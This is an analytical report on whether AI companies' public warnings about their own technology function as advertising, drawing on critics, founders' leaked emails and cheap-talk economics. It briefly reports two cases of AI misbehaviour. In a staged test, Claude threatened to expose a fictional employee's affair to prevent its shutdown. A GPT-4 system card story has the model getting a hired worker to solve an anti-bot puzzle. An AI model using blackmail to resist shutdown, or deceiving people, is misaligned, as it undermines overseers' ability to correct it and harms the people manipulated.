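# Do AI companies advertise by warning? Danger messages, commercial pressure and what employees can say

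## What the critics claim, and where the idea came from

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often tell the public that their own technology could do serious harm. Their executives have spoken of mass unemployment, break-ins to the world's computers and human extinction, while the companies have kept building and selling AI systems. Many journalists, scholars and campaigners believe that the warnings work as advertising, because a machine that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. In this report, a *danger message* is any public statement by an AI company that its own technology could cause serious harm.

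Other industries do not warn that their own products may end civilisation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the AI warnings to a hypothetical announcement before take-off, in which Boeing's head of safety says that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, looked for precedents among dangerous industries and found that they played down the risks instead. American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research, a response that cast doubt on the evidence against smoking. Nuclear power companies always played down either the chance of an accident or its size.

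Kayser-Bril concludes that talk of catastrophe must benefit the AI companies. The economics writer Noah Smith considers the same behaviour terrible salesmanship. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but would leave the whole family unable to work and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would show the salesman out and call the FBI.

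The companies most often accused are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Google is the third large American developer of frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, but it can pay for them out of its older advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business and must pay for data centres full of costly chips before they know what a new model will earn, so they depend on investors. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up. Both companies now aim to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, begins the critics' argument with this need for money. He argues that the most valuable companies in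 history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, because otherwise it is hard to see what investors are paying for.

### Expectations that bring in money

Researchers use the word "hype" for expectations that attract money and attention to a technology before results exist, so an expectation can be hype and still turn out to be right. A new technology has no record of sales or failures, which leaves investors with little to go on except a story about what it will become. If enough people believe the story, their money pays for the engineers and machines that might make it true, and seeing others invest makes holding back feel risky. In their book *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams argue that hype has moved from the margins of business to the mainstream and that firms can now organise and calculate it.

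Expectations of this kind tend to rise fast and then fall when results disappoint. The consultancy Gartner charted this pattern as the "hype cycle", in which a technology passes from inflated expectations through disillusionment to steady use, though Belsunces Gonçalves reports that other scholars find the chart inaccurate and too simple. In the same paper, Belsunces Gonçalves introduces the term *deep hype* for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them now, so they avoid the disappointment that ends an ordinary cycle. The term fits some danger messages much better than others. It fits a forecast that AI may kill everyone within ten years, but not a claim that a model can break into a particular operating system, because engineers can test that claim. The paper is theoretical and based on a reading of public statements. It explains how such expectations could keep money flowing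 but does not establish how much money they brought in.

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examined company websites, public remarks by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles about chatbots, and found that both awe and dread fed the attention to chatbots. Elon Musk expressed both in 2022 when he called ChatGPT "scary good". But Bareis defines hype as promotion that is opportunistic, exaggerated and implausible, so anyone who calls a danger message hype in this sense has already assumed that the danger is overstated, a claim that needs evidence.

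### Criti-hype, from critics to companies

In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published the essay "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". He complained about critics who accept and spread inflated claims about a technology's power, and called such criticism *criti-hype*. For example, if a company boasts that its software can steer what millions of people think, a critic who repeats the boast helps the company, even if the critic calls that power terrible rather than wonderful. Writers on hype often pair the term with "wishful worries", a phrase Bareis credits to Brock, which means problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face.

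*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) describes the harm this mistake can do when software, such as programs that supposedly detect emotions or criminality in a face, can never do what its sellers promise. Sharma warns that when campaigners and officials discuss only whether emotion recognition is biased, they lend legitimacy to the premise that it recognises emotions. A law against bias would then leave a useless product on the market, certified as fair.

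The meaning of "criti-hype" soon changed. Vice, introducing a podcast about Vinsel's essay, remarked that social media, genetics and AI could ruin us all, or at least that people tell you so "when they're selling something". By October 2026, Jones (2026) was defining criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Vinsel had faulted critics for repeating boasts without checking them. Jones is describing a sales technique, and showing that someone is using one requires knowing something about their motives.

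Critics also suspected the sellers' motives without relying on Vinsel's term. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists writers who thought Musk raised alarms about AI to increase sales. It dismisses their view, arguing that commercial pressure makes the AI race hard to stop and that voicing concern matters anyway.

When critics attack a sensational story about AI, they also draw attention back to it and away from other subjects. Bareis admitted this problem in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*.

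### The main episodes

- In 2019 OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2 from general release as too dangerous, and later released it.
- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, as Fortune (2026) recounts.
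- In the same month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave it only to selected companies.
- In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that went viral.

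Critics often cite the two documents of 2023 together, although they are rather different as evidence. The pause letter, which Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Bareis and Kayser-Bril both stress that nobody paused, and Kayser-Bril suspects that the letter had some other purpose. But an outside organisation published the letter and addressed it to the AI laboratories, so the laboratories' refusal to stop is weak evidence about the sincerity of the people who asked them to. Musk is an exception, since he signed and went on developing AI.

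The extinction statement fits the charge better because people building the technology signed it. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported more than 350 signatories to the 22-word statement, among them Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Anthropic's head also signed. Critics immediately called the statement hype.

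### Motive, effect and accuracy

The phrase "sales pitch" combines three claims that need different evidence. The *motive claim* is that companies issue danger messages for commercial gain. The *effect claim* is that the messages bring commercial gain, whether or not companies intend it. The *accuracy claim* is that the messages overstate AI's dangers or capabilities.

Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a company announces that its new model can break into banks. If the sales department writes the announcement to win security contracts, but the model really can do it and the frightened banks buy elsewhere, only the motive claim is true. If engineers publish the same true finding because they fear a wave of thefts, and the banks rush to buy, only the effect claim is true. If equally sincere engineers have misread a test, the model cannot break into anything,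 and the announcement wins no customers, only the accuracy claim is true.

Published arguments often mix claims about motive with claims about effect. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour treats the insiders' warnings as a way of saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment. The accompanying observation that the warnings have not hurt business gives only slight support even to the claim about effect, since warnings could leave business unharmed without helping it. The title of Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) alleges a motive, but Marx's argument that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors is a claim about effect.

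Serazio argues more carefully that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not", and that they can be both alarmist and advertising. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that talk of extinction makes a company's product look powerful and sophisticated, gives its executives influence over regulation, and encourages investment. It adds that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote the same corporate interests without intending to. These arguments don't depend on anyone being insincere, so evidence that the speakers are sincere would not refute them.

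The motive claim is harder to support. For the tobacco industry, Kayser-Bril can cite a specific meeting, including its date and hotel. For AI, he can only conjecture. He suggests that the executives may have secretly agreed on their strategy in the spring of 2023, but thinks it more likely that they noticed the power of the story and pushed ahead. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes an argument that does not require documents. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they ought to be doing everything they can to stop the other laboratories, and if they do not, they are profiting from the anxiety of millions. He finds both possibilities monstrous. His argument may work as a moral charge, but it does not show which possibility is true.

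### Four kinds of danger message

The most familiar danger messages are predictions by executives. According to Smith, Altman once put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2 per cent and later called it "big enough to take seriously", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25 per cent, and once at 10. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* also cites two predictions about work. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the next month Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman forecast that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. These job forecasts have dates, so they are easier to check than a 25 per cent chance of disaster, which is compatible with almost anything short of disaster.

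Companies also issue danger messages in their test reports. A *system card* is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and known failures. The card for GPT-4 contains a much-repeated story in which the model gets a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that OpenAI left out the prompts and the human interventions, which supports the accuracy claim for this one story. Quanta also observes that system cards look like compulsory safety labels, although companies publish them voluntarily, and tentatively suggests that a frightening card may be better advertising than any a company could buy. The missing details alone don't show why OpenAI left them out.

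In a *restricted release*, a company gives only chosen users access to a model because of the dangers it says the model poses, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The company acts on its warning as well as stating it, and may lose sales, at least for a while.

Some warnings appear in legal disclosures. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files an S-1, a document for the securities regulator that must describe the serious risks to investors. A company that hid a known danger could face lawsuits. The wish to impress people is therefore a poor explanation for why an S-1 contains a warning, though it might still influence the wording.

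Coxon's resignation fits none of these kinds. Jones still counts it as criti-hype, but Coxon had just left the company and was no longer speaking for it.

### The objection from the left

Some determined opponents of the AI industry think arguing about hype is mostly wasted effort. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they criticise. They define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it cannot do, now or soon. Calling something hype is therefore a claim about what the tool can do, and they think that claim is often beside the point.

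One of their examples is a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The software will flag the wrong people. But if the aim is to deport more people and frighten the rest into silence, the errors help, because nobody can tell who will be next. Better software would not fix this. Their argument about wages is similar. An employer who wants to pay less can use a program that does worse work than the employee, as long as it is cheaper and customers will put up with it. Fast fashion and flat-pack furniture took over markets in much the same way, with goods that fell apart. The advertising is aimed at investors and corporate buyers, but workers hear it as a threat. On this view, telling an office worker that the prediction about her job is a sales pitch does not help her much.

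Blix and Glimmer concede that there is plenty of hype, that rebutting false claims remains important, and that most critics who use the word "hype" know that honest marketing would not solve the political problem. They also define hype more narrowly than hype researchers do. Belsunces Gonçalves told Hendrix that hype is a matter of power, because only a minority of people have the platforms and the standing to make others believe in a future. Studying hype in that sense is already a way of studying the political project.

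A hype critic can push back hardest on the wage example, because a threat of replacement frightens people only as far as they believe it. LPE Project argues that the hype-driven story about AI is what enables employers to demand more intensive work for lower pay. It adds that some companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or brought in gig workers. In those cases, showing that AI could not do the work would have taken away a threat the employer could bargain with. Where the software was good enough to undercut workers anyway, the threat would have remained, and Blix and Glimmer seem to be right about those cases.

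## Do the companies believe their own warnings?

If executives warn of danger in order to advertise, they should begin once they have something to sell, sound more frightened in public than in private, and stop when the warnings cost them money. If they are sincere, they should have voiced their fear before they had products, expressed it in private letters, and kept warning even at some expense. None of these tests is conclusive, because someone who plans to found a company can start advertising early, a private email may be a pitch to its recipient, and sincere people sometimes change their minds.

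### Before there was anything to sell

Altman published the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In it he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, because most goals can make use of resources that people are now using. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to arrive but less likely to kill everyone, and he reported that most people in the field believed superhuman machines were many years off.

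Other founders wrote about the dangers of AI before they started their companies. Shane Legg ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by suggesting that careful preparation might avert disaster. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) five years before they helped found Anthropic. That paper is about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, so it shows that they were interested in safety early, but not that they feared extinction.

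Altman's case is less clear than the date of his post suggests. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told a conference audience in June 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", and that he had just invested in a company doing AI safety research. Later that month he sent Musk a plan for a new AI laboratory. Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the year before, according to the Future of Life Institute's collection of company statements, so a suspicious reader could take Altman's post as groundwork for a pitch to a rich man who already feared AI. But this would not explain Legg's thesis, and Altman would have had to plan the pitch some months ahead.

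### What the founders wrote to one another

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, arguing that it had illegally turned itself from a charity into a business. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and that the judge dismissed the case in May 2026. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. But the lawsuit made public a decade of private messages, which are the best available evidence of what any AI company's founders told each other.

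Altman's private messages from 2015 show both fear of AI and rivalry with Google. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In October he proposed that he and Musk sit on a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, as Field recounts in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The following month he planned to write the rule into the organisation's bylaws and mention it in researchers' employment contracts, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. He discussed these arrangements in private, which suggests that the danger was not only a story for the public.

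Musk sounded at least as worried. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief", even if it took time away from Tesla and SpaceX. But in the same exchange he wanted a name for the laboratory that "doesn't sound too ominous", and he avoided references to the Turing test because it suggested replacing humans. A month later he and Altman drafted the opening paragraphs of the launch announcement, which Musk saw entirely as a way to attract talented staff. Both men's drafts mentioned benefit to humanity but not extinction. In 2015, then, the founders were more alarming in private than in the text they were drafting for the public, the reverse of what the advertising hypothesis predicts.

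In these messages, they most often feared a competitor. Musk contrasted his plans with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In September 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that their goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, but said the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself.

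Fear of a rival can be real and still be convenient for someone who wants to build the technology. Thinking that AGI is most dangerous in Google's hands is a reason to raise money and go faster, whereas thinking it is dangerous in anybody's hands is a reason to stop. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars. In their September email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the idea of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. If two people who had worked with him for almost two years could not tell, outsiders should probably be cautious about inferring his motives from speeches.

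A few notes and messages suggest that OpenAI's founders knew a reputation for responsibility was useful. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contains notes of a 2017 call about creating a for-profit company. Musk said they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", and Sutskever suggested describing the mission as reducing existential risk by building friendly AGI. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that the moral high ground was "our biggest tool". He thought that keeping it would require more work on safety and a willingness to lose a reckless race. The founders were not discussing how to profit from frightening people. OpenAI, an interested party, selected the call notes and released them to discredit Musk during the lawsuit.

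The investors' document of August 2018 is harder to classify. It warned in a large purple box that investors in OpenAI might lose all their money and would be wise to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Taken literally, this discourages investment, but it also implies that the company may build something that makes money obsolete. When Altman sent the document to Musk, he wrote that he was not doing this for the money and did not plan to take any shares, though he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI.

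The latest of these exchanges is the least informative, because Altman had good reason to agree with Musk whatever he believed. In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman called Musk his hero and told him how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk then texted that "the fate of civilization is at stake", and Altman agreed (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026).

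Nothing in Field's list of exhibits describes danger messages as a way to sell AI. This is some evidence that the founders didn't see them that way, because they were candid about money and control. The evidence is limited, though, because the lawyers were looking for documents about OpenAI's legal structure rather than its publicity, and most of the messages in the list date from before ChatGPT. No comparable archive exists for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, has said that executives voice more fear in private than in public. If he is right, the pattern of 2015 continues today.

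### When the warnings became expensive

In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to require licences and outside audits for powerful AI. Two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute contrasts his 2023 warning of "lights out for all of us" with his 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he expected the arrival of superhuman AI to feel "impressive but manageable".

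Altman's change on licensing is consistent with his having supported rules only while they were hypothetical. Calling for licences carried little risk for OpenAI when Congress had no licensing law to pass, and it made the company look responsible. His change of tone is harder for the critics to explain. OpenAI was raising more money in 2025 than ever before, so if fear persuades investors, he had good reason to keep warning. He may have changed his mind after watching hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without catastrophe, adapted to a government that disliked regulation, or decided that reassurance sells a consumer product better. The last two motives are self-interested, but they would mean he was advertising with optimism rather than warnings.

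In November 2025 OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman called the public's fear of AI justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the columnist found this response hollow because Altman had warned about AI for a decade while his company lobbied against regulation. The columnist nevertheless thinks the chief executives' warnings were honest, citing Mythos's ability to find flaws in old software. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

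Platformer also quoted a memo to staff from OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on the belief that AI belongs in the hands of a small elite, and that OpenAI's positive message would eventually win. Critics could quote her to support the motive claim, but she was describing a competitor she wanted to beat. The memo is better evidence about OpenAI, because Dresser led its sales and evidently did not believe that fear was the best way to sell.

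Anthropic kept warning through the same period. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* put the charge of "safety theater" to Amodei. He replied that some of the company's claims "just can be verified now". Others would depend on the future, he said, and "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can". His point about verification is fair for test results. In one staged experiment, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to expose a fictional employee's affair unless he stopped its shutdown, and other laboratories can try the same set-up on their own models. For forecasts, Amodei is asking people to wait and see. But his reply mostly addressed whether the warnings are accurate, not the company's motive for making them.

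What a company gives up is better evidence of its motives than what it says. In early 2026 the Pentagon said it would sever ties with Anthropic over the company's safety requirements, and hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Palazzolo, Woo and colleagues reported in *Anthropic CEO* (2026) that Amodei called OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to employees. Anthropic had stuck to its terms and stood to lose a very large customer. Conditions on how a customer may use AI are not quite the same as a danger message, and a public quarrel with the Pentagon may please other customers. Even so, it is difficult to see why a company that cared only about sales would have chosen that quarrel.

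### Who warns and who does not

If danger messages were simply a sales technique, the companies that most need outside money should use them most. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025 and found that Anthropic and its leaders regularly volunteer warnings of extreme risks, while OpenAI and its leaders do so sometimes. Google's corporate communications rarely mention such risks, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out". So far, the pattern fits the critics' view, since Google can pay for its own research.

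The advertising explanation fits other companies less well. DeepMind belongs to Google and does not have to raise money from investors, yet Hassabis and Legg regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews. Musk's xAI does have to raise money, but its corporate communications do not discuss these risks, though Musk himself has put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 per cent. Mistral, a French developer, also depends on investors, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the whole rhetoric of AGI was about creating God, and that he was an atheist. Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, called fears of extinction "complete B.S.". A company's tone seems to match its leaders' convictions more closely than its need for money.

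Dismissals of the danger deserve as much suspicion as warnings about it. Mistral and Meta have both given away models for anyone to download, and strict safety rules would threaten that practice, so they benefit from saying the danger is imaginary. The Future of Life Institute's comparison is also weak evidence, because the institute did not state how it chose or coded the quotations, and it campaigns for restrictions on AI.

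### Counting the words

More systematic studies exist, though none measures belief. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, grouping variants such as "safe", "safely" and "safety" together. "Risk" appeared 12 times in 2021, 45 times in 2022, 203 times in 2023 and 386 times in 2024. "Safe" and its variants appeared 24 times in 2021 and 687 times in 2024.

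ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the talk of risk grew just when OpenAI had a product that millions of people wanted. That fits the first prediction of the advertising hypothesis. But the numbers are raw counts, and a company that publishes more articles will use most words more often. An article that promises customers a safe product also adds to the count for "safe", just as a warning does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the timing: ChatGPT drew interest and investment to AI, and the faster development then made more people worry.

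Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, read 14 texts that AI executives had published since 2017. He labelled sentences as expressing or resisting an excessive faith in technology, then subtracted one total from the other to score each text. The executives differed widely, and after ChatGPT's release they moved further apart while becoming more favourable to technology overall. When they acknowledged a risk, they often went on to propose more technology as the remedy. This is perhaps the most useful finding for the critics, because a warning that ends by recommending the speaker's own product resembles a sales pitch. But it rests on one researcher's reading of a small set of texts, and Pérez-Urbina cautions that the scores do not measure what anyone believes.

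The largest study, *Unmitigated?* (2026), coded the public statements of 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks, counting any statement that recognised a risk as real or relevant. Its sample is poorly suited to this question because it leaves out several of the leading AI developers, which had not yet sold shares to the public.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

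Defenders of the AI companies often point out that guilty industries deny harm, as the cigarette makers did. Exxon told the public that climate science was too uncertain to act on, while its own scientists had been forecasting global warming accurately since the late 1970s (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023). AI executives have instead volunteered their fears, although denial was the obvious way for a dangerous industry to protect its sales.

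This shows that the AI companies are behaving differently, but not that they are more honest. A tobacco company gained nothing by admitting that cigarettes cause cancer, because that effect is no use to a smoker. But when an AI company admits that its product is dangerous, it also tells customers that the product is powerful. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon could usually use the same abilities to help make vaccines.

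The older industries were also denying damage that had already begun and for which people could sue them, whereas most of the famous AI warnings concern harm that has not happened. A company could speak freely about human extinction in the 2030s and still play down harm its chatbot has already caused. Wilfley and colleagues cite the journalist Karen Hao's argument that OpenAI's executives have done something similar by stressing catastrophe and drawing attention away from problems such as lost jobs. The charge fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose chief executive often talks about lost jobs.

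The archives of the tobacco and oil companies became notorious because they showed that people inside knew of dangers the companies publicly denied. The OpenAI emails of 2015 also show more fear than the launch announcement did, but this gap between private and public statements was much smaller, because Altman and Musk had both already spoken publicly about extinction. If the gap has persisted, as Coxon's account implies, the companies' warnings understate what their leaders believe.

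### Honest beliefs that happen to sell

Most of this evidence suggests that the warnings were sincere, at least those the founders gave in the early years. But it weakens the critics' case much less than it seems to, because a sincere belief can be commercially useful without anyone planning it.

Suppose a hundred people set out to found AI companies, each with an honest opinion about what AI will become. Some expect slightly better office software, so they ask for modest sums and fail to interest ambitious researchers. Others expect a machine that could remake the world or end it. They ask for billions, and some of them find investors who share the vision and recruits who want to take part. After ten years, the second group runs the largest laboratories. Its members have believed what they say all along, but investors and recruits chose them partly because of that belief.

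The OpenAI emails show signs of this process. In December 2015, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first employees, he reported that the employees were in high spirits because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever had convinced reputable people that AGI could arrive within ten years. He also said there was a very large appetite for investing.

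In Brockman's account, the belief that AGI was near attracted the money. He did not mention fear. Investors may have been choosing founders who expected AI to be enormously powerful, and those founders were also afraid because they had good reason to fear such power. Mistral and Meta attracted money and researchers without that fear, so it can't have been a requirement. Investors were also rewarding beliefs that made AI look worth billions, whether or not those beliefs were true, so the companies' defenders can't treat the founders' sincerity as strong evidence that the warnings are accurate.

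Both this kind of selection and ordinary sincerity would produce fear expressed early or in private, so Altman's blog post and the emails are consistent with either. Testing for selection would require comparing the beliefs of successful founders with those of founders who failed to raise money.

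## How a warning can work as an advertisement

A warning can raise a company's standing only if it changes what people believe about it. Critics say that when people hear a machine is dangerous, they conclude that it must be powerful, and therefore very valuable. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

A dangerous AI model seems powerful only if the harm it can do takes skill. A warning that a model can find unknown flaws in operating systems suggests that the model is capable, because a weak model couldn't find them. But buyers should be put off by a warning that a model deletes its users' files, since that is a defect, like bad brakes on a car.

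A powerful model makes money only if customers can use its abilities and can't get them more cheaply elsewhere. A bank might pay well for a model that finds flaws in its software, but it has no use for one that can help design a biological virus unless the same ability helps with something the bank needs. If three companies have equally powerful models, competition may lower prices so much that customers get most of the value.

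### How far a warning should shift belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the shift. Imagine 100 AI laboratories, 20 of which have a breakthrough model, and an investor who can't tell which ones. Suppose that laboratories with a breakthrough issue a danger message 60 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented.) Then 12 of the 20 strong laboratories warn, and so do 8 of the 80 weak ones. Of the 20 laboratories that warn, 12 have a breakthrough, so a warning raises the investor's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent:

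P(breakthrough | warning) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Suppose the weak laboratories notice that warnings impress investors and begin to issue them 40 per cent of the time. The strong laboratories still produce 12 warnings, but the weak ones now produce 32. The investor's estimate after hearing a warning falls to 12 in 44, or about 27 per cent. If the weak laboratories warned as often as the strong ones, a warning would leave the estimate at 20 per cent, where it started, even if every strong laboratory were still telling the truth.

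Warnings can also become less informative when the people giving them are sincere. A chief executive who believes that AI may end the world will probably say so whether his company's latest model is good or bad, so his warning reveals very little about that model. It may persuade investors that AI in general will be powerful, but this helps his competitors as much as him. The 2023 extinction statement, signed by hundreds of people from rival organisations, could have advertised the industry, but it was a poor way to advertise any one company in it.

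### When a warning pays

The commercial gain from a warning depends on what the audience would have believed if the company had kept quiet. In the example without imitators, 80 laboratories stay silent and 8 of them have a breakthrough, so silence lowers the investor's estimate to 10 per cent. With imitators, it lowers the estimate only to about 14 per cent. If V is the extra value that investors would give a company they were sure had a breakthrough, and C is what the warning costs the company, the warning pays when

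V × (belief after a warning − belief after silence) > C

If V is $10 billion, the difference between 60 and 10 per cent is worth $5 billion. Once there are imitators, the difference is between 27 and 14 per cent, which is worth about $1.3 billion. A warning that cost the company $2 billion would therefore be very profitable at first but would lose money after imitators appeared.

A warning may hurt the company that issues it. It may encourage lawmakers to regulate the company, help somebody sue by showing that the company knew of the danger, or frighten customers. Marketing research presented by the American Marketing Association found that describing AI as better than humans can make consumers feel that humanity is under threat, especially if AI already makes them anxious. The researchers expected companies to keep making this claim, so they developed an extra message to calm the people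 it alarmed.

These losses and gains fall on different people. A licensing law also binds a company's competitors, so the company that gave the warning bears only part of the burden. But it can't send its warning to investors alone, and a sentence that makes a shareholder think of profits may also make a hospital cancel a contract.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out when such a message can still carry information. In their model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message to the receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They proved that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will be vague, revealing only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further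 assumptions, the receiver learns more when their interests are closer.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the result with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether she has high or low ability. If she would be miserable in a job that doesn't suit her, she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. An AI company raising money seems to be in much the same position as Sally in the second case, because it wants investors to think its models are powerful whether they are or not.

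Many real cases lie between these extremes. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), a set of notes for economics students at MIT, provides formulas that can be applied to an example. Suppose that the power of a company's model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the company would like investors to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. A much higher figure would lead them to expect results the company could not deliver. If it announced an exact figure, investors would subtract 10, so the company would add another 10, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

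Investors can sometimes believe two vague descriptions when they couldn't believe exact figures. Suppose companies below 30 call their model "ordinary" and companies above 30 call theirs "dangerous". Investors who hear "ordinary" assume 15, the middle of that range, and investors who hear "dangerous" assume 65. A company at 20 would like them to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, the company truthfully calls its model "ordinary". But if companies wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would work, and investors would learn nothing from the word "dangerous".

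Wolitzky also describes a seller who only wants to make a sale but can still be believed. The seller has two products and earns the same from either, and the customer will buy one at most. Telling the customer which product is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, and the seller has no reason to lie. By the same logic, a company that always wants to look powerful might be believable when it reports that its model is more dangerous at hacking than at biology. This works only while the company doesn't care which danger people think is greater. If security customers pay better than drug companies, it will claim that hacking is the greater danger.

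Real listeners are less trusting and less cynical than these models can make them. In theory, an audience can always treat cheap talk as noise, which leaves the speaker no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when people share a language. They think listeners start with the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Critics of AI companies are asking the same question. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, which may be why danger messages carry any information.

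### Signals that are costly to fake

Danger messages aren't strictly cheap talk if they lead to regulation and lawsuits. But a cost makes a message believable only if it is higher for someone who is bluffing. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed why, using education as an example.

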